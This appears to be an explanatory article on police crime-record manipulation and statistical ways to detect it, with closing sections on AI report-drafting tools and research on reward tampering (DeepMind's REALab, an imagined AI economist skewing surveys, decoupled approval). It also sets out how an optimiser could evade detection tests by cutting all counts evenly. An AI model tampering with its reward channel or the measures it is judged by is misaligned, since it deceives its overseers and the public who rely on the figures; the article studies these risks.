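Staff at the crime-recording centres recorded crimes all day and knew the rules. Their 98% rate is still less impressive than it looks, because call handlers mostly sent them less serious cases that did not need an officer to attend.

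Once police in England and Wales had recorded a crime, they usually classified it correctly, as HMIC found in 96% of the records it reviewed. An audit of crime records alone would therefore have found an error rate of about 4% and missed the much larger number of crimes that police failed to record.

Police also lowered *r* by cancelling crimes they had already recorded. HMIC reviewed 3,246 such decisions in cases of violence, robbery and rape, and judged 664 wrong, including 220 of the 1,077 rape decisions. It found no errors in the 88 decisions it checked in Staffordshire, but 49 in the 88 it checked in Hampshire. HMIC did not review decisions in proportion to how many each force made, so the national total of errors is only indicative.

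### Did the police do it on purpose?

HMIC could not say how many of the missing crimes police had left out deliberately. It examined the 1,159 unrecorded crimes from the incident logs and attributed about half to poor supervision and 21% to ignorance of the rules. In most of the rest, either the police or the victim had stopped pursuing the matter. These categories don't exclude manipulation, because "poor supervision" included cases where the log gave no good reason for not recording a crime, and an officer who left out a crime to help meet a target is unlikely to have written that in the log.

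The direction of the errors doesn't show whether officers meant to lower recorded crime either. The national audit looked for crimes that police had failed to record but not for non-crimes they had recorded by mistake, so it could find errors in only one direction. Earlier HMIC checks for the opposite error found one case among more than 300 incidents in Kent and none among almost 3,000 from eight forces. Recording errors were therefore heavily skewed towards under-recording. Officers trying to keep recorded crime down would produce this pattern, but so would officers trying to avoid paperwork.

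Differences between forces are more suggestive. In the incident logs, West Midlands police had recorded 328 of the 332 crimes that HMIC found, or 99%, while Greater Manchester police had recorded 265 of 388, or 68%. HMIC warned against judging a force by these small, unweighted samples, and the warning matters for most forces. Surrey's sample, for example, contained only 72 such crimes. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 30 points between two large urban forces. The cause could be training, supervision, software or targets, and the audit alone can't distinguish between them.

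Inspectors also wrote to 20 witnesses who had told a parliamentary committee about improper pressure. Two replied, and neither supplied firm evidence. In an online survey, about a fifth of the officers and staff who made recording decisions said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record a crime. People with a grievance were more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. But several forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. Targets probably account for some of the missing crimes, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

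### What later inspections found

The share of reported crime that police record has since risen from 80.5% in 2014 (which HMIC had rounded to 81%) to 94.8% in 2025, according to HMICFRS. Norfolk's police and crime commissioner gives the 2025 rates as 93.6% for violent crime and 95.9% for sexual offences. HMICFRS's *Improvements made in how forces are recording crime* reports more than 5.3 million recorded crimes in the year to March 2025. If the 94.8% rate applied to all crime, police would still have left about 290,000 reported crimes unrecorded that year.

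These inspections may have caused some of the improvement. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, audited crime records four times between 2003 and 2007. HMIC tracked the later decline in recording by comparing police figures with the victim survey, and thought that stopping the audits had contributed to it.

Regular inspection also gives forces a new score to improve. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*, inspectors visit each force roughly every three to five years and still select incidents by opening code. A force could raise its grade by recording crime more carefully, or by logging more doubtful calls under non-crime codes, which would keep those calls out of the sample. These results contain no evidence that forces have kept calls out this way. Checking some calls logged under non-crime codes would make it harder to do so.

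In January 2014, before HMIC finished its inspection, the UK Statistics Authority ruled that police-recorded crime figures no longer met the required standard, and they lost the "National Statistics" quality mark. They remained official statistics, although The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* describes them as having lost that status. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* later reviewed nine forces and expressed greater confidence in the data, though a favourable review does not by itself restore the quality mark. It also asked the Home Office, the inspectorate and ONS to combine what they know about recording quality in each force.

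### Los Angeles: teaching a computer to find misclassified assaults

*Times Investigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) re-checked Los Angeles police records and found that nearly 1,200 violent crimes had been recorded as minor offences in the year to September 2013. Nearly all were aggravated assaults, the serious kind that counts towards the violent crime figure. Correct classification would have raised recorded aggravated assaults by 14% and recorded violent crime by 7%, according to Westside Today (2014).

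The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD records reveal flaws in crime reporting* shows that the police already knew about the problem. In a 2012 internal audit, the department found that officers had misclassified 3% of the cases it examined as minor assaults. Including those cases would have raised the month's count of aggravated assaults by about 10%. A 3% error rate can have this effect when the files examined outnumber the recorded aggravated assaults by more than three to one. A police chief who quoted only the 3% would be accurate but would leave out most of the problem.

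The newspaper's reporters then wanted to know how long this had gone on. Reading eight years of assault reports would have taken too long, so they used a text classifier, a program that learns to sort documents from examples people have already sorted. The Los Angeles Times' *How we reported this story* (2015) explains that the program learned from the earlier review which key words marked an assault as serious or minor, then searched the records from 2005 to 2012 for likely errors. The reporters refined the program and examined a random sample of nearly 2,400 minor crimes, stratified by category, to see how many police had classified correctly.

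The sample is essential because a classifier also makes mistakes. Suppose a program flags 12,000 of 100,000 minor-assault reports. Reviewers read 400 of the flagged reports and find that 240 (60%) describe serious assaults, so an estimated 7,200 of all the flagged reports do. To find cases the program missed, they also read 400 of the other 88,000 reports. Four of these (1%) describe serious assaults, which adds an estimated 880. The best estimate of the total is therefore about 8,080, a third lower than the number the program flagged. The margin of error on the 880 is nearly as large as the figure itself.

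The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015) estimated that police had misclassified 14,000 serious assaults between 2005 and autumn 2012. Correcting the errors would have raised the recorded number of serious assaults by 16% and violent crimes by 7%. These increases are close to the result for 2013, so the errors may have lowered the totals without changing the trend much. But an eight-year average could hide a few years in which misclassification became more common.

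If an officer leaves the knife out of the narrative, neither a human reviewer who reads only the file nor a classifier trained on police narratives can detect it. The classifier also learns the reviewers' mistakes. A sample of crimes recorded as minor can reveal serious assaults that police downgraded, but not minor assaults that they recorded as serious, so estimating the net effect on the count requires checking crimes recorded as serious too.

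Senior officers accepted that the department made errors. Time quoted Assistant Chief Michel Moore, who oversaw the crime-tracking system, as saying that the errors could have a "corrosive effect" on public trust and that the department was committed to removing as many as possible. The inspector general of the city's police commission, the civilian body that oversees the department, also investigated. The resulting report, the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Crime Classification Practices*, starts from the newspaper's 2014 findings. WitnessLA's *Eight Years of Misclassified Crime* mentions a further audit, from October 2015, which found similar errors in the 2014 figures, so the problem had continued beyond the year the newspaper first studied. None of these figures shows that officers misclassified assaults on purpose.

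Some police forces now want software to help record crimes. Devon and Cornwall PCC's *How effectively do the police record crime* (2025) says a planned AI crime-recording app is expected to "ensure consistent performance" in cases involving vulnerable victims. However, an app that misread one type of assault would misread it every time, whereas officers might make different mistakes. The force had checked 50 cases involving vulnerable adults and 50 involving children, and found four missed crimes. This was a dip sample, which HMIC defines as a small, non-random selection that can't support a firm estimate. Having people check a random sample of calls would test the app and the officers in the same way.

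### Dallas, November 2026

Brown (2026), in *Dallas investigating potential inaccuracies in crime reports*, reported on 19 November that Dallas was investigating whether its statistics showing a drop in violent crime were wrong. The city auditor, Rory Galter, had told city leaders that the data might contain inaccuracies but that nobody yet knew how many, according to Focal News' *Dallas Launches Audit of Violent Crime Data After Auditor Flags Possible Misreporting* (2026). Police Major Steve Bishop acknowledged that officers had downgraded some offences, including aggravated robberies, but said the problem was not extensive. The council's finance committee voted to keep the audit, which is due during the city's current fiscal year. As of 20 November the audit had produced no error rate, so it is not yet evidence for or against the reported fall in crime.

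Earlier audits don't settle the question. In 2010 a city auditor called the department's statistics "substantially correct", according to NBC DFW's *City Audit Finds Some Problems With Dallas Crime Stats* (2010). The City of Dallas' *Audit of Dallas Police Department's Efforts to Protect Victims of Domestic Violence* (2025) took a random sample of 60 from 21,830 assaults that police had not classified as domestic violence, and found no mistakes. But when a sample of *n* contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 5%, or more than 1,000 cases. The auditors also checked only whether the assaults were domestic, so they would have passed a stabbing by a stranger that police had recorded as a minor assault.

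The new audit must determine whether the department has controls to ensure the figures it sends to the FBI are accurate. Auditors could answer that by reading procedures, as the inspector general did in Washington. Cara Mendelsohn, a council member, wants them to find out whether police are downgrading crimes, which would require re-checking a sample of records. To test Bishop's claim, they could start with emergency calls about armed robberies and see how many appear in the police figures as something less serious.

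## Detection from patterns in the published figures

Auditors need case files or call recordings to re-check a sample, and police departments seldom give outsiders either. Reporters and researchers with only the published figures can compare them with a count of the same harm from another source, or look for patterns that honest recording would be unlikely to produce.

### Comparing the figures with an outside count

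Let *s* be the combined share of incidents that victims report, the police record and the headline categories include, so *s* = *q* × *r* × *c*. Measured crime is then *M* = *H* × *s*, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *M* = log *H* + log *s*

A fall in either term lowers *M*. To separate them, an outsider needs a benchmark, meaning a count that doesn't depend on the police. Hospital treatment, insurance claims, death records and victim surveys are the usual candidates. If *B* is the benchmark, *J* the number of incidents of the kind it tracks and *b* the share of those it includes, then log *B* = log *J* + log *b*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

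log *M* − log *B* = (log *H* − log *J*) + (log *s* − log *b*).

*H* cancels only if both series track the same harm, so that *J* equals *H* or stays in fixed proportion to it. Even then, a change in the gap equals the change in log *s* only if *b* is steady.

Suppose recorded stabbings in a city fall from 1,000 to 700, while the number of stab wounds that hospitals treat falls from 500 to 450. In natural logarithms, log *M* falls by 0.36 and log *B* by 0.11. If both conditions hold, log *s* falls by the remaining 0.25. That means there were 10% fewer stabbings, and the share of stabbings that reached the published figure fell by 22%.

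Data series with similar names often measure different harms, so the ratio between them can change even when recording practices don't. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (2026) reports that gun assaults fell by 22% in 2025 and aggravated assaults by 9%. Suppose both falls were real, and hospital treatment for serious assaults of every kind also fell by 9%. The ratio of police-recorded gun assaults to hospital-treated assaults would fall by 14%, and the police would seem to have hidden one gun assault in seven even if they had recorded them all.

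The benchmark's coverage can also change over time. Surgeons may save more victims, so that killings fall while attacks do not. Insurers may raise the amount customers have to pay towards each claim, so that owners of cheap cars stop claiming. A victim survey can change its questions, as the American one did in 1992. Outsiders may wrongly suspect tampering if *b* rises while the police record crime as before. If *b* and *s* fall together, the comparison hides the fall in *s*.

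A fall in *s* also does not show that the police caused it, because *s* depends partly on whether victims report crimes. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research by Desmond and colleagues on Milwaukee, where people in minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Recorded crime there could have fallen relative to hospital figures without any officer changing a record. Isaac also cites Baumer and Lauritsen, who found that American victims reported a growing share of crimes between 1973 and 2005. Such a rise in *q* can conceal a fall in *r*.

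Chance also limits what a victim survey can detect in a single city. If 100 of 2,000 respondents have suffered a theft, the margin of error is nearly 20% of the estimate, so a survey of that size could easily miss a fall of a fifth in *s*.

Looking at changes also misses tampering that has gone on at the same rate throughout, though comparing cities may help a little. In 1970, Philadelphia reported fewer Index crimes than any other of the ten largest American cities, while Baltimore, with less than half its population, reported over 60% more. Seidman and Couzens gathered from specialists that Philadelphia's figures were a standing joke. The city had under-recorded crime before. A police commissioner who took office in 1952 found that one district had handled 5,000 more complaints than it had recorded, and after he centralised recording, the city reported 28,560 major crimes for 1953, against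 16,773 for 1951. But cities also differ in how much crime they have, so such comparisons can do little more than suggest where to look.

### Thefts just below $50

Without an outside count of thefts in Washington, Seidman and Couzens compared larcenies of $50 or more with smaller larcenies, which the Crime Index left out. Both counts should rise and fall with the amount of stealing, but an officer who undervalues stolen goods lowers the count of large thefts and raises the count of small ones.

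"Getting the Crime Rate Down" dates the change in pressure to August 1969, when Jerry Wilson became Washington's chief of police. He had reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their areas. The share of larcenies at or above $50 was generally rising in large American cities, as inflation pushed more thefts over the fixed threshold each year. Washington's share also rose until 1969, but it dropped sharply in 1970. Between those two years the city's Index fell by 2,918 offences. Larcenies of $50 or more, the offences officers could most easily downgrade, accounted for 2,094 of that fall, or 72%.

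The formal test used 48 months of seasonally adjusted data, from July 1967 to June 1971. Up to August 1969, each additional large theft in a month was associated with about 1.24 additional small ones. After that the figure was 0.31, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A Chow test, which measures how much better two separate lines fit the data than a single line, gave a value of 86, when anything above about 5 would have been significant at the 1% level.

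The figure of 86 is probably too high. The test assumes that each month's error is independent of the previous month's, but here the errors were correlated, so the 48 months contained less information than 48 independent observations would have. Seidman and Couzens acknowledged this and pointed out that the break was obvious on a graph anyway.

The police had another explanation. Stations had once listed many petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in a complaint book alongside dog bites, and these never reached the central records. Wilson ordered an end to the books in November 1969. Recorded minor thefts would then have risen with no change in how officers valued stolen goods. The test can produce this kind of false alarm because any reform that brings more small thefts into the records lowers the share of large ones. When Seidman and Couzens removed thefts under $5 from the data,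 nearly the same pattern remained. This is fairly good evidence against the police explanation, although it can't rule out some other change that affected thefts of $5 to $50.

They also looked, more casually, at 29 other cities. Baltimore showed a similar pattern, as did Atlanta, Chicago, Cleveland, Oakland and Seattle for some months. This is weaker evidence than the Washington result, because anyone who looks through nine years of figures for 29 cities without a particular date in mind will probably find some odd stretches by chance.

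A consulting firm, Ernst & Ernst, later audited Washington's figures, including samples of larcenies that police had valued at between $35 and $65. The share below $50 rose from 41% to 54% to 64% over the three years to June 1972. Of the 74 valuation errors the auditors found, 64 made the theft look less serious and nine made it look more serious. After correction, the share below $50 no longer rose steadily, going from 32% to 48% to 43%. The auditors had better information for the last year, when forms began to include the victim's own valuation, so they may have missed more errors in the earlier years. The audited figures also start too late to compare Wilson's time with the period before it.

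An outsider who had the recorded value of each theft could run a more precise test. If officers record values honestly, the number of thefts should fall gradually as the value rises. Suppose the surrounding amounts suggest about 100 thefts valued at $45 to $49 and 95 at $50 to $54, but the records contain 155 and 40. Officers have then probably moved about 55 thefts from above $50 to below it. Economists call such a pile-up next to a threshold "bunching".

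Recorded values can bunch just below $50 without any manipulation, because many shops price goods at $49.95. One check is whether the bunching moves when the threshold does. Washington's police used a $100 threshold to report larcenies until July 1967, when they switched to $50, and the FBI abolished the $50 threshold in January 1973 by including every larceny in the Index. Bunching that officers created to suit the $50 threshold should have appeared only between those dates, whereas shop prices would have produced it before and after as well.

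### Unfounded rapes in cities with CompStat

The FBI's removal of the $50 line also made Seidman and Couzens's test obsolete, so Eckhouse used unfounding, another kind of manipulation that shows up in national data. Police departments send the FBI the number of reports they have unfounded, so anyone can calculate the share of reports that were unfounded. She argued that officers can unfound a rape more easily than a car theft because many people wrongly believe that false allegations of rape are common.

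Her theory predicted that closer monitoring would push officers towards work with guaranteed results, and she tested it on 47 large police departments between 1990 and 2013. The departments adopted CompStat, or something like it, at different times. Her regression has roughly this form:

outcome = city effect + year effect + *β* × CompStat + controls + error

CompStat is 0 before a department adopts the system and 1 afterwards. The city effect accounts for lasting differences between cities, and the year effect for national trends. *β* estimates how much the outcome changed in cities that adopted CompStat, beyond what these effects predict.

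Eckhouse gives an increase of 1.9 percentage points in the share of rapes that police unfounded. The regression estimates are 2.0 points without demographic controls and 1.6 with them. The average share was 6.8%, so 1.9 points is a relative increase of 28%. But the effect on the published rape figure is small, because if police unfound 8.7% of reports rather than 6.8%, the number they keep falls by only 2%.

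Better record-keeping might also raise the number of reports that police formally unfound. Eckhouse therefore ran the same regression on car thefts and murders, where she expected no manipulation of this kind. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Without controls, the car theft estimate was 0.5 points, a quarter of the equivalent figure for rape, although she describes the car theft and murder estimates as an order of magnitude smaller than the one for rape.

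The test assumes that the true share of unfounded reports did not jump when a city adopted CompStat, but it could have. A department might begin formally recording weak rape complaints that officers had previously ignored, and then unfound many of them. That would improve recording, but it would also raise the unfounded share for rape without changing the share for car theft. A new chief who arrived with CompStat might also have changed the sex crimes unit. If CompStat's effect grows over time, cities that adopted it early are also a poor comparison for those that adopted it later, and a regression of this form can give a misleading average effect.

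Most other ways of lowering the count leave no trace in the FBI data, so Eckhouse treats her result as a lower bound on manipulation.

She also found that departments with CompStat made more arrests for minor offences, at least 3,500 more a year per city excluding New York and about 20,000 more including it. Clearance rates for serious crime rose, but more than half of the improvement for rape came from the increase in unfounding.

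The estimated change in recorded serious crime was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 6,300 incidents a year, or about 13% in a city with 50,000 serious crimes. This result also limits what one can say about tampering. If CompStat had led police to hide a large share of serious crime, *M* should have fallen unless *H* had risen to make up for it.

### What digits can show

Some auditors look for fraud in the digits of the numbers themselves. Benford's law describes how often each first digit appears in many collections of figures that range widely in size, such as the populations of towns. The expected share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is

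log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the figures in many large data sets should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Invented figures often don't follow this pattern, so a poor fit can lead an auditor to look more closely at a set of accounts.

The FBI's national and state crime totals conform to Benford's law. Murder, rape and robbery fit it less well than other offences, but rarer crimes produce smaller counts, which may not vary enough in size for the law to apply. The poorer fit alone is therefore not a sign of tampering.

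A more basic problem with digit tests is that police who tamper with crime figures rarely invent a total. They alter individual records, which a computer then counts. If officers downgrade four of a station's 47 robberies, the station reports 43, and nothing about the digits in 43 is suspicious. A digit test is more likely to catch a commander who makes up the monthly total.

Isaac used a related test on the last digit, which should be about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 if the counts are large and varied enough. People are bad at making up random digits. In one experiment he describes, 458 students each wrote 25 supposedly random digits, and 70% never wrote the same digit twice in a row, compared with about 8% of truly random sequences of that length.

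Isaac examined property crime figures from three Los Angeles police divisions to see whether PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, had led officers to manipulate them. The divisions had used the program in a pilot that began in November 2011. The last digits departed significantly from an even spread in two months in the Foothill division and one month in Southwest, and in no month of the pilot in North Hollywood. The departures seemed to grow in all three divisions during the pilot, but none of the increases was statistically significant. They trended upward in North Hollywood after the pilot, and Isaac describes this trend as significant at the 5% level in his text but marks it only at 10% in his table.

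Isaac took the digit patterns as partial evidence that the technology had altered how crime was measured, which seems to overstate what they show. In Foothill, 1, 2 and 3 made up more than half of the last digits, where an even spread would give 30%. But Isaac counted crimes by small reporting districts. If a district averages three property crimes a month, the last digit will be a 1, 2 or 3 about 60% of the time by chance, because most counts have only one digit. His own condition that the counts be large enough may therefore not have held. Testing many months also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, we should expect about two of every 40 months with honest figures to look suspicious.

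Isaac acknowledged that digit tests detect only one kind of anomaly, and that the Los Angeles Times had found most of the city's misclassification in violent crime, which he did not test.

### Lowering every count by the same share

An optimiser who knew about these tests could avoid them by spreading its changes evenly. Suppose a city records 4,000 thefts of $50 or more and 6,000 smaller ones, and only the larger ones count towards the headline figure. Insurers receive 2,000 claims for the larger thefts. The next year there is just as much theft, but the police want the headline figure to fall by 20%. They could undervalue 800 of the larger thefts, or they could refuse to record one theft in five, whatever its value:

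| | Thefts of $50 or more | Thefts under $50 | Share at $50 or more | Insurance claims | Large thefts per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Next year, undervaluing 800 thefts | 3,200 | 6,800 | 32% | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| Next year, refusing a fifth of all thefts | 3,200 | 4,800 | 40% | 2,000 | 1.6 |

The headline figure falls by the same amount whether the police undervalue thefts or refuse to record them. A threshold test detects the undervaluing, because the share of thefts at $50 or more drops from 40% to 32%. It can't detect the refusals, which leave that share at 40%. The refusals also cause no bunching, because they remove the same proportion of thefts at every value. Benford's law doesn't help, because a collection of numbers that follows it will still do so after every number is multiplied by 0.8. Comparing police records with insurance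 claims can reveal both practices, since in each case the police record 20% fewer large thefts per claim.

This works only if the claims are independent of the police. Insurers often want a police report before they pay for a theft. If victims whom the police turned away could not claim, the number of claims would fall to 1,600, and there would still be two recorded thefts for every claim. A victim survey doesn't have this weakness, but it would need a large sample to detect a change of 20%.

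### New York's figures against outside records

The best-known comparison of a long fall in recorded crime with outside records is from New York. In *The City that Became Safe* (2011), the criminologist Franklin Zimring examined the years 1990 to 2009, when police figures showed homicide falling by 82%, robbery by 84% and car theft by 94%. He accepted that readers had reason to doubt these figures, because they came from the department that received credit for the fall.

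For homicide, he compared the police count with health department records of deaths. The annual trends had a correlation of 0.999. Two series can be this closely correlated without being equal, because correlation measures only whether they move together. If killings had fallen in a straight line by 82%, and the police had gone from hiding none of them to hiding one in ten, the correlation would still have been above 0.999. The comparison therefore shows that the police did not invent the decline, but they could still have concealed a modest number of killings.

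Homicides are hard, but not impossible, to hide. Eckhouse cites a *Chicago* magazine investigation which found that Chicago police had labelled some suspicious deaths "noncriminal death investigations". One was that of a woman found naked in an abandoned warehouse, with signs that she had been tied to a chair and gagged. Police and health records can also differ for innocent reasons, because a death record may classify a killing in self-defence as a homicide even though no crime took place.

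For car theft, Zimring obtained figures from two insurance industry bureaus. The more complete set showed a decline of just over 90%, after allowing for changes in population, against 94% in the police figures. The benchmark equation uses the ratio of the remaining levels. Recorded thefts fell to 6% of their 1990 level and claims to a little under 10%, so the number of recorded thefts per claim fell by more than a third. This could be because police under-recorded thefts, more owners bought theft cover, or insurers counted some losses differently. Even if under-recording explains the whole difference, car theft in New York fell by about 90%.

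The evidence on robbery is less direct. Killings during robberies fell even more than other robberies, which fell by 84%. Scientific American's *How New York City Beat Crime*, a later article by Zimring, explains that a citywide office reports these killings, while precincts report ordinary robberies. That office is separate from the precinct commanders but still part of the police. Killings can fall faster than robberies if fewer robbers carry guns or more victims survive, so the drop in killings may overstate the fall in robbery. The article also says that victim surveys confirmed the declines in robbery and burglary, but it does not give the figures.

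### How a real decline and false records can both exist

Zimring's comparisons are compatible with the accounts from New York's retired commanders, who reported more pressure to downgrade crimes after CompStat arrived. The commanders were describing changes to *s*, the share of crimes recorded, while most of Zimring's evidence concerns the size of the fall in *H*, the actual amount of crime. If recorded crime falls by 80% and *s* falls by a quarter, which would be a very large amount of tampering, *H* has still fallen by 73%. To produce the whole 80% fall without preventing any crime, police would have to leave out four of every five crimes they used to count.

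Tampering also has to grow to keep producing a decline. If robbery stayed the same, a precinct that reported a 4% fall every year for 19 years would be hiding more than half of all robberies by the end, and somebody would probably notice.

A commander under pressure at a CompStat meeting only needs to report slightly less crime than last year, and a few altered files can account for all of a 2% or 3% fall. Zimring's evidence, though strong for the two decades as a whole, is therefore weak for any single year in a single precinct.

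Researchers also disagree about whether CompStat itself reduces crime. Zimring judged that it had probably helped to do so in New York, while Eckhouse found no fall in recorded serious crime when large cities adopted it. Zimring acknowledged that he could not isolate CompStat's effect, because New York had also hired thousands of officers and concentrated them in the places with the most crime. Eckhouse estimated an average effect across many cities, which could be close to zero even if CompStat worked in one of them.

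Records kept independently of the police also covered only two of the seven Index crimes, homicide and car theft. Car theft, like homicide, is hard to hide, because an owner who wants to claim on insurance has a reason to insist on a police report. Neither the health department nor the car insurers counted the other thefts that, according to retired commanders, police had undervalued.

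## AI systems that act on their own measurements

People wrote the misleading crime records described so far. Software now drafts some police reports, and police compile crime statistics from those reports, so the software has become part of the recording process. Nobody has yet documented a case in which such a system was optimised for a lower crime figure and produced one. The evidence that AI systems tamper with measurements comes from simulated worlds and tests of programming skill.

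### Software that drafts crime reports

The best-known product is Draft One, which the American police equipment company Axon released in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body-worn camera, and a customised version of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative, which the officer edits and signs. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) counted at least 21 departments that had tried it. Axon now claims about 600 departments, 600,000 reports and 300,000 hours saved, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on a Turkish technology site. That is half an hour per report, but the hours are estimated from surveys of Axon's customers.

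Other products act more directly on the offence code. Mark43, whose records system let Washington's police submit reports without narratives, says in *ReportAI* that its AI fills in key fields of a report as well as the narrative. Peregrine (2023), a data company, advertises software that translates local offence codes into the FBI's categories. A wrong rule for one code would misclassify every offence recorded under it.

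It isn't clear that the drafting tools save time. Officers who tried the system described in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) estimated that it saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their usual writing time. But *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a randomised trial of another tool that found no change in the time officers took. The trial deserves more weight because it had a comparison group and didn't rely on officers' impressions.

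Errors in the drafts matter more for crime statistics. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One on a past case. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage she said there had been no threats.

An officer is supposed to catch such mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced officers to correct reports containing errors. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI drafts and knew it was an exercise, so officers at work might do better or worse.

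Drafts that invent knives would raise the count of serious offences, while omitting real ones would lower it, and there is no particular reason to expect these errors to cancel out. According to Mustafa and Husain, the tools that researchers have studied use only the camera's audio. If a victim points to a bruise without describing it, the draft will omit the injury unless the officer adds it. Audio-only drafting may therefore understate violence, though nobody seems to have measured this.

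Axon's AI drafting tool has checks that insert obvious errors to see whether officers remove them and require a minimum amount of editing. Records that Mother Jones obtained show that departments almost always switched these features off. In Lafayette, Indiana, the police also switched off the notice that identified a report as AI-drafted, so outsiders could no longer pick out those reports for a re-check audit.

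### What the law requires

Utah was the first American state to require police to disclose when they use AI to draft reports, and California became the second in October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI written police reports spur states regulate emerging practice*. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported in July 2026 that there was no consistent national framework.

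California's law, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. Every page of an AI-drafted report must name the program and state that AI wrote some or all of the text, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. Police must also keep earlier drafts. *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, says this covers all drafts, while a California Assembly analysis of the bill mentions only the first.

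The first draft is the most useful for checking crime figures. If it mentions a knife and the signed report doesn't, a reviewer can see that somebody removed that detail and ask why. When an officer writes a report from scratch, there is no record of what they left out. The law could therefore make downgrading by officers easier to detect than it was before they had the software.

According to *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder, the law applies when AI drafts a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The law seems not to cover software that only suggests an offence code or translates one into an FBI category, even though these steps affect crime statistics.

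Courts have also begun to question police narratives drafted with AI. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a suspected drunk driver because he could not tell how much of the arrest narrative an AI had written. In another case, he gave a Draft One narrative limited weight for a similar reason. These decisions protect suspects, but if an AI draft turns a robbery into a theft, the victim may never get a hearing where anyone asks who wrote the narrative.

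### How a coding tool might learn to downgrade

According to Mustafa and Husain, earlier studies of the police tools measured adoption and time saved but not accuracy. A change in the mix of offence codes could therefore have gone unnoticed. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the software has not affected the figures, but it does mean that nobody should claim it has.

Software could learn to downgrade crimes from supervisors' corrections, even if nobody scored it on the crime rate. Suppose 150 of a city's 1,000 street robberies are borderline because the victim described only a slight push. Officers record all 150 as robberies, and supervisors who worry about the robbery figure change 10% of them to thefts, which lowers the count by 15. If officers recorded these incidents as thefts instead, supervisors would object to only 2% of them.

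A developer then trains software to suggest the code that supervisors are most likely to accept. For borderline incidents, supervisors accept "theft" 98% of the time and "robbery" 90% of the time, so the software learns to suggest theft in all 150 cases. Supervisors change three of them back to robbery, and the other 147 drop out of the robbery count. The supervisors are as biased as before, but the software has made the effect of their bias almost ten times as large.

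No vendor is known to train a coding tool this way. Axon says it adjusted its model to reduce invented statements, which is unrelated to the crime count. The example matters because supervisor acceptance is a natural measure of quality, and a developer could choose it without wanting less recorded crime.

### A world in which the reward is a pair of blocks

Many AI agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and gradually repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. In most experiments, the agent cannot interfere with the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that a team at DeepMind built without that protection.

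The agent moves through rooms collecting apples, and its designers want it to collect as many as possible. But it never receives the true score directly. The simulation stores each reward as the distance between a base block and an offset block on the floor, and the agent receives whatever that distance is.

Suppose the agent has earned a reward of 1. The simulation places the offset block one unit to the right of where the base block originally stood. If the agent has dragged the base block 30 units to the left, the blocks are 31 units apart, so the agent receives 31. Every later reward will also be 30 too high, because the simulation keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position. Moving only the offset block changes the reward temporarily, because the simulation puts it back at the next step.

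In the terms used for crime figures, the apples are the outcome and the distance between the blocks is the measure. Tampering is easier to study in REALab than in a police force because the researchers know the true reward at every step. They can subtract it from the reward the agent received to find the exact error in the measure. Nobody can calculate this error for crime figures, because the true number of crimes, *H*, is unknown.

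The comparison still doesn't show whether an agent intended to tamper. An agent may knock a block over while reaching for an apple, and Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to maintain the equipment. They recommend comparing each agent with a baseline that has nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

### The AI economist

Kumar and colleagues also give several imagined examples from outside the simulation. In the one closest to crime statistics, an AI agent manages an economy and earns a reward based on unemployment, inflation, output and inequality. It might influence survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while just as many people are out of work, or make small changes to accounting methods that raise measured output.

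Survey wording could easily lower measured unemployment without anyone finding a job. Suppose 1,000 people are in the labour force and 60 of them are unemployed, a rate of 6%. Statisticians normally count people as unemployed only if they have looked for work recently. If a stricter question about job-seeking reclassifies 15 of the 60 as outside the labour force, the rate falls to 45 out of 985, or about 4.6%. The change resembles the online robbery form with too many required fields, and an official could defend it as a better definition.

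Like Christiano's scenario about law enforcement, the AI economist is a thought experiment. No agent in REALab managed an economy or changed a survey. The experiments test a narrower claim, that ordinary reinforcement learning will lead an agent to interfere with its reward when interference is possible and yields more reward than doing the task.

### Decoupled approval, step by step

An agent usually learns from its own tampering. If it moves a block and receives a high reward, it becomes more likely to move blocks again. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to prevent this by seeking feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes.

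Their method replaces rewards with approval, a supervisor's score for how good an action would be, including its later consequences. At each step:

1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It will carry out one of them and ask the supervisor about the other.
3. It carries out the first action, which may disturb the blocks.
4. The supervisor scores the second action as a choice in the original situation, and the score reaches the agent through the blocks.
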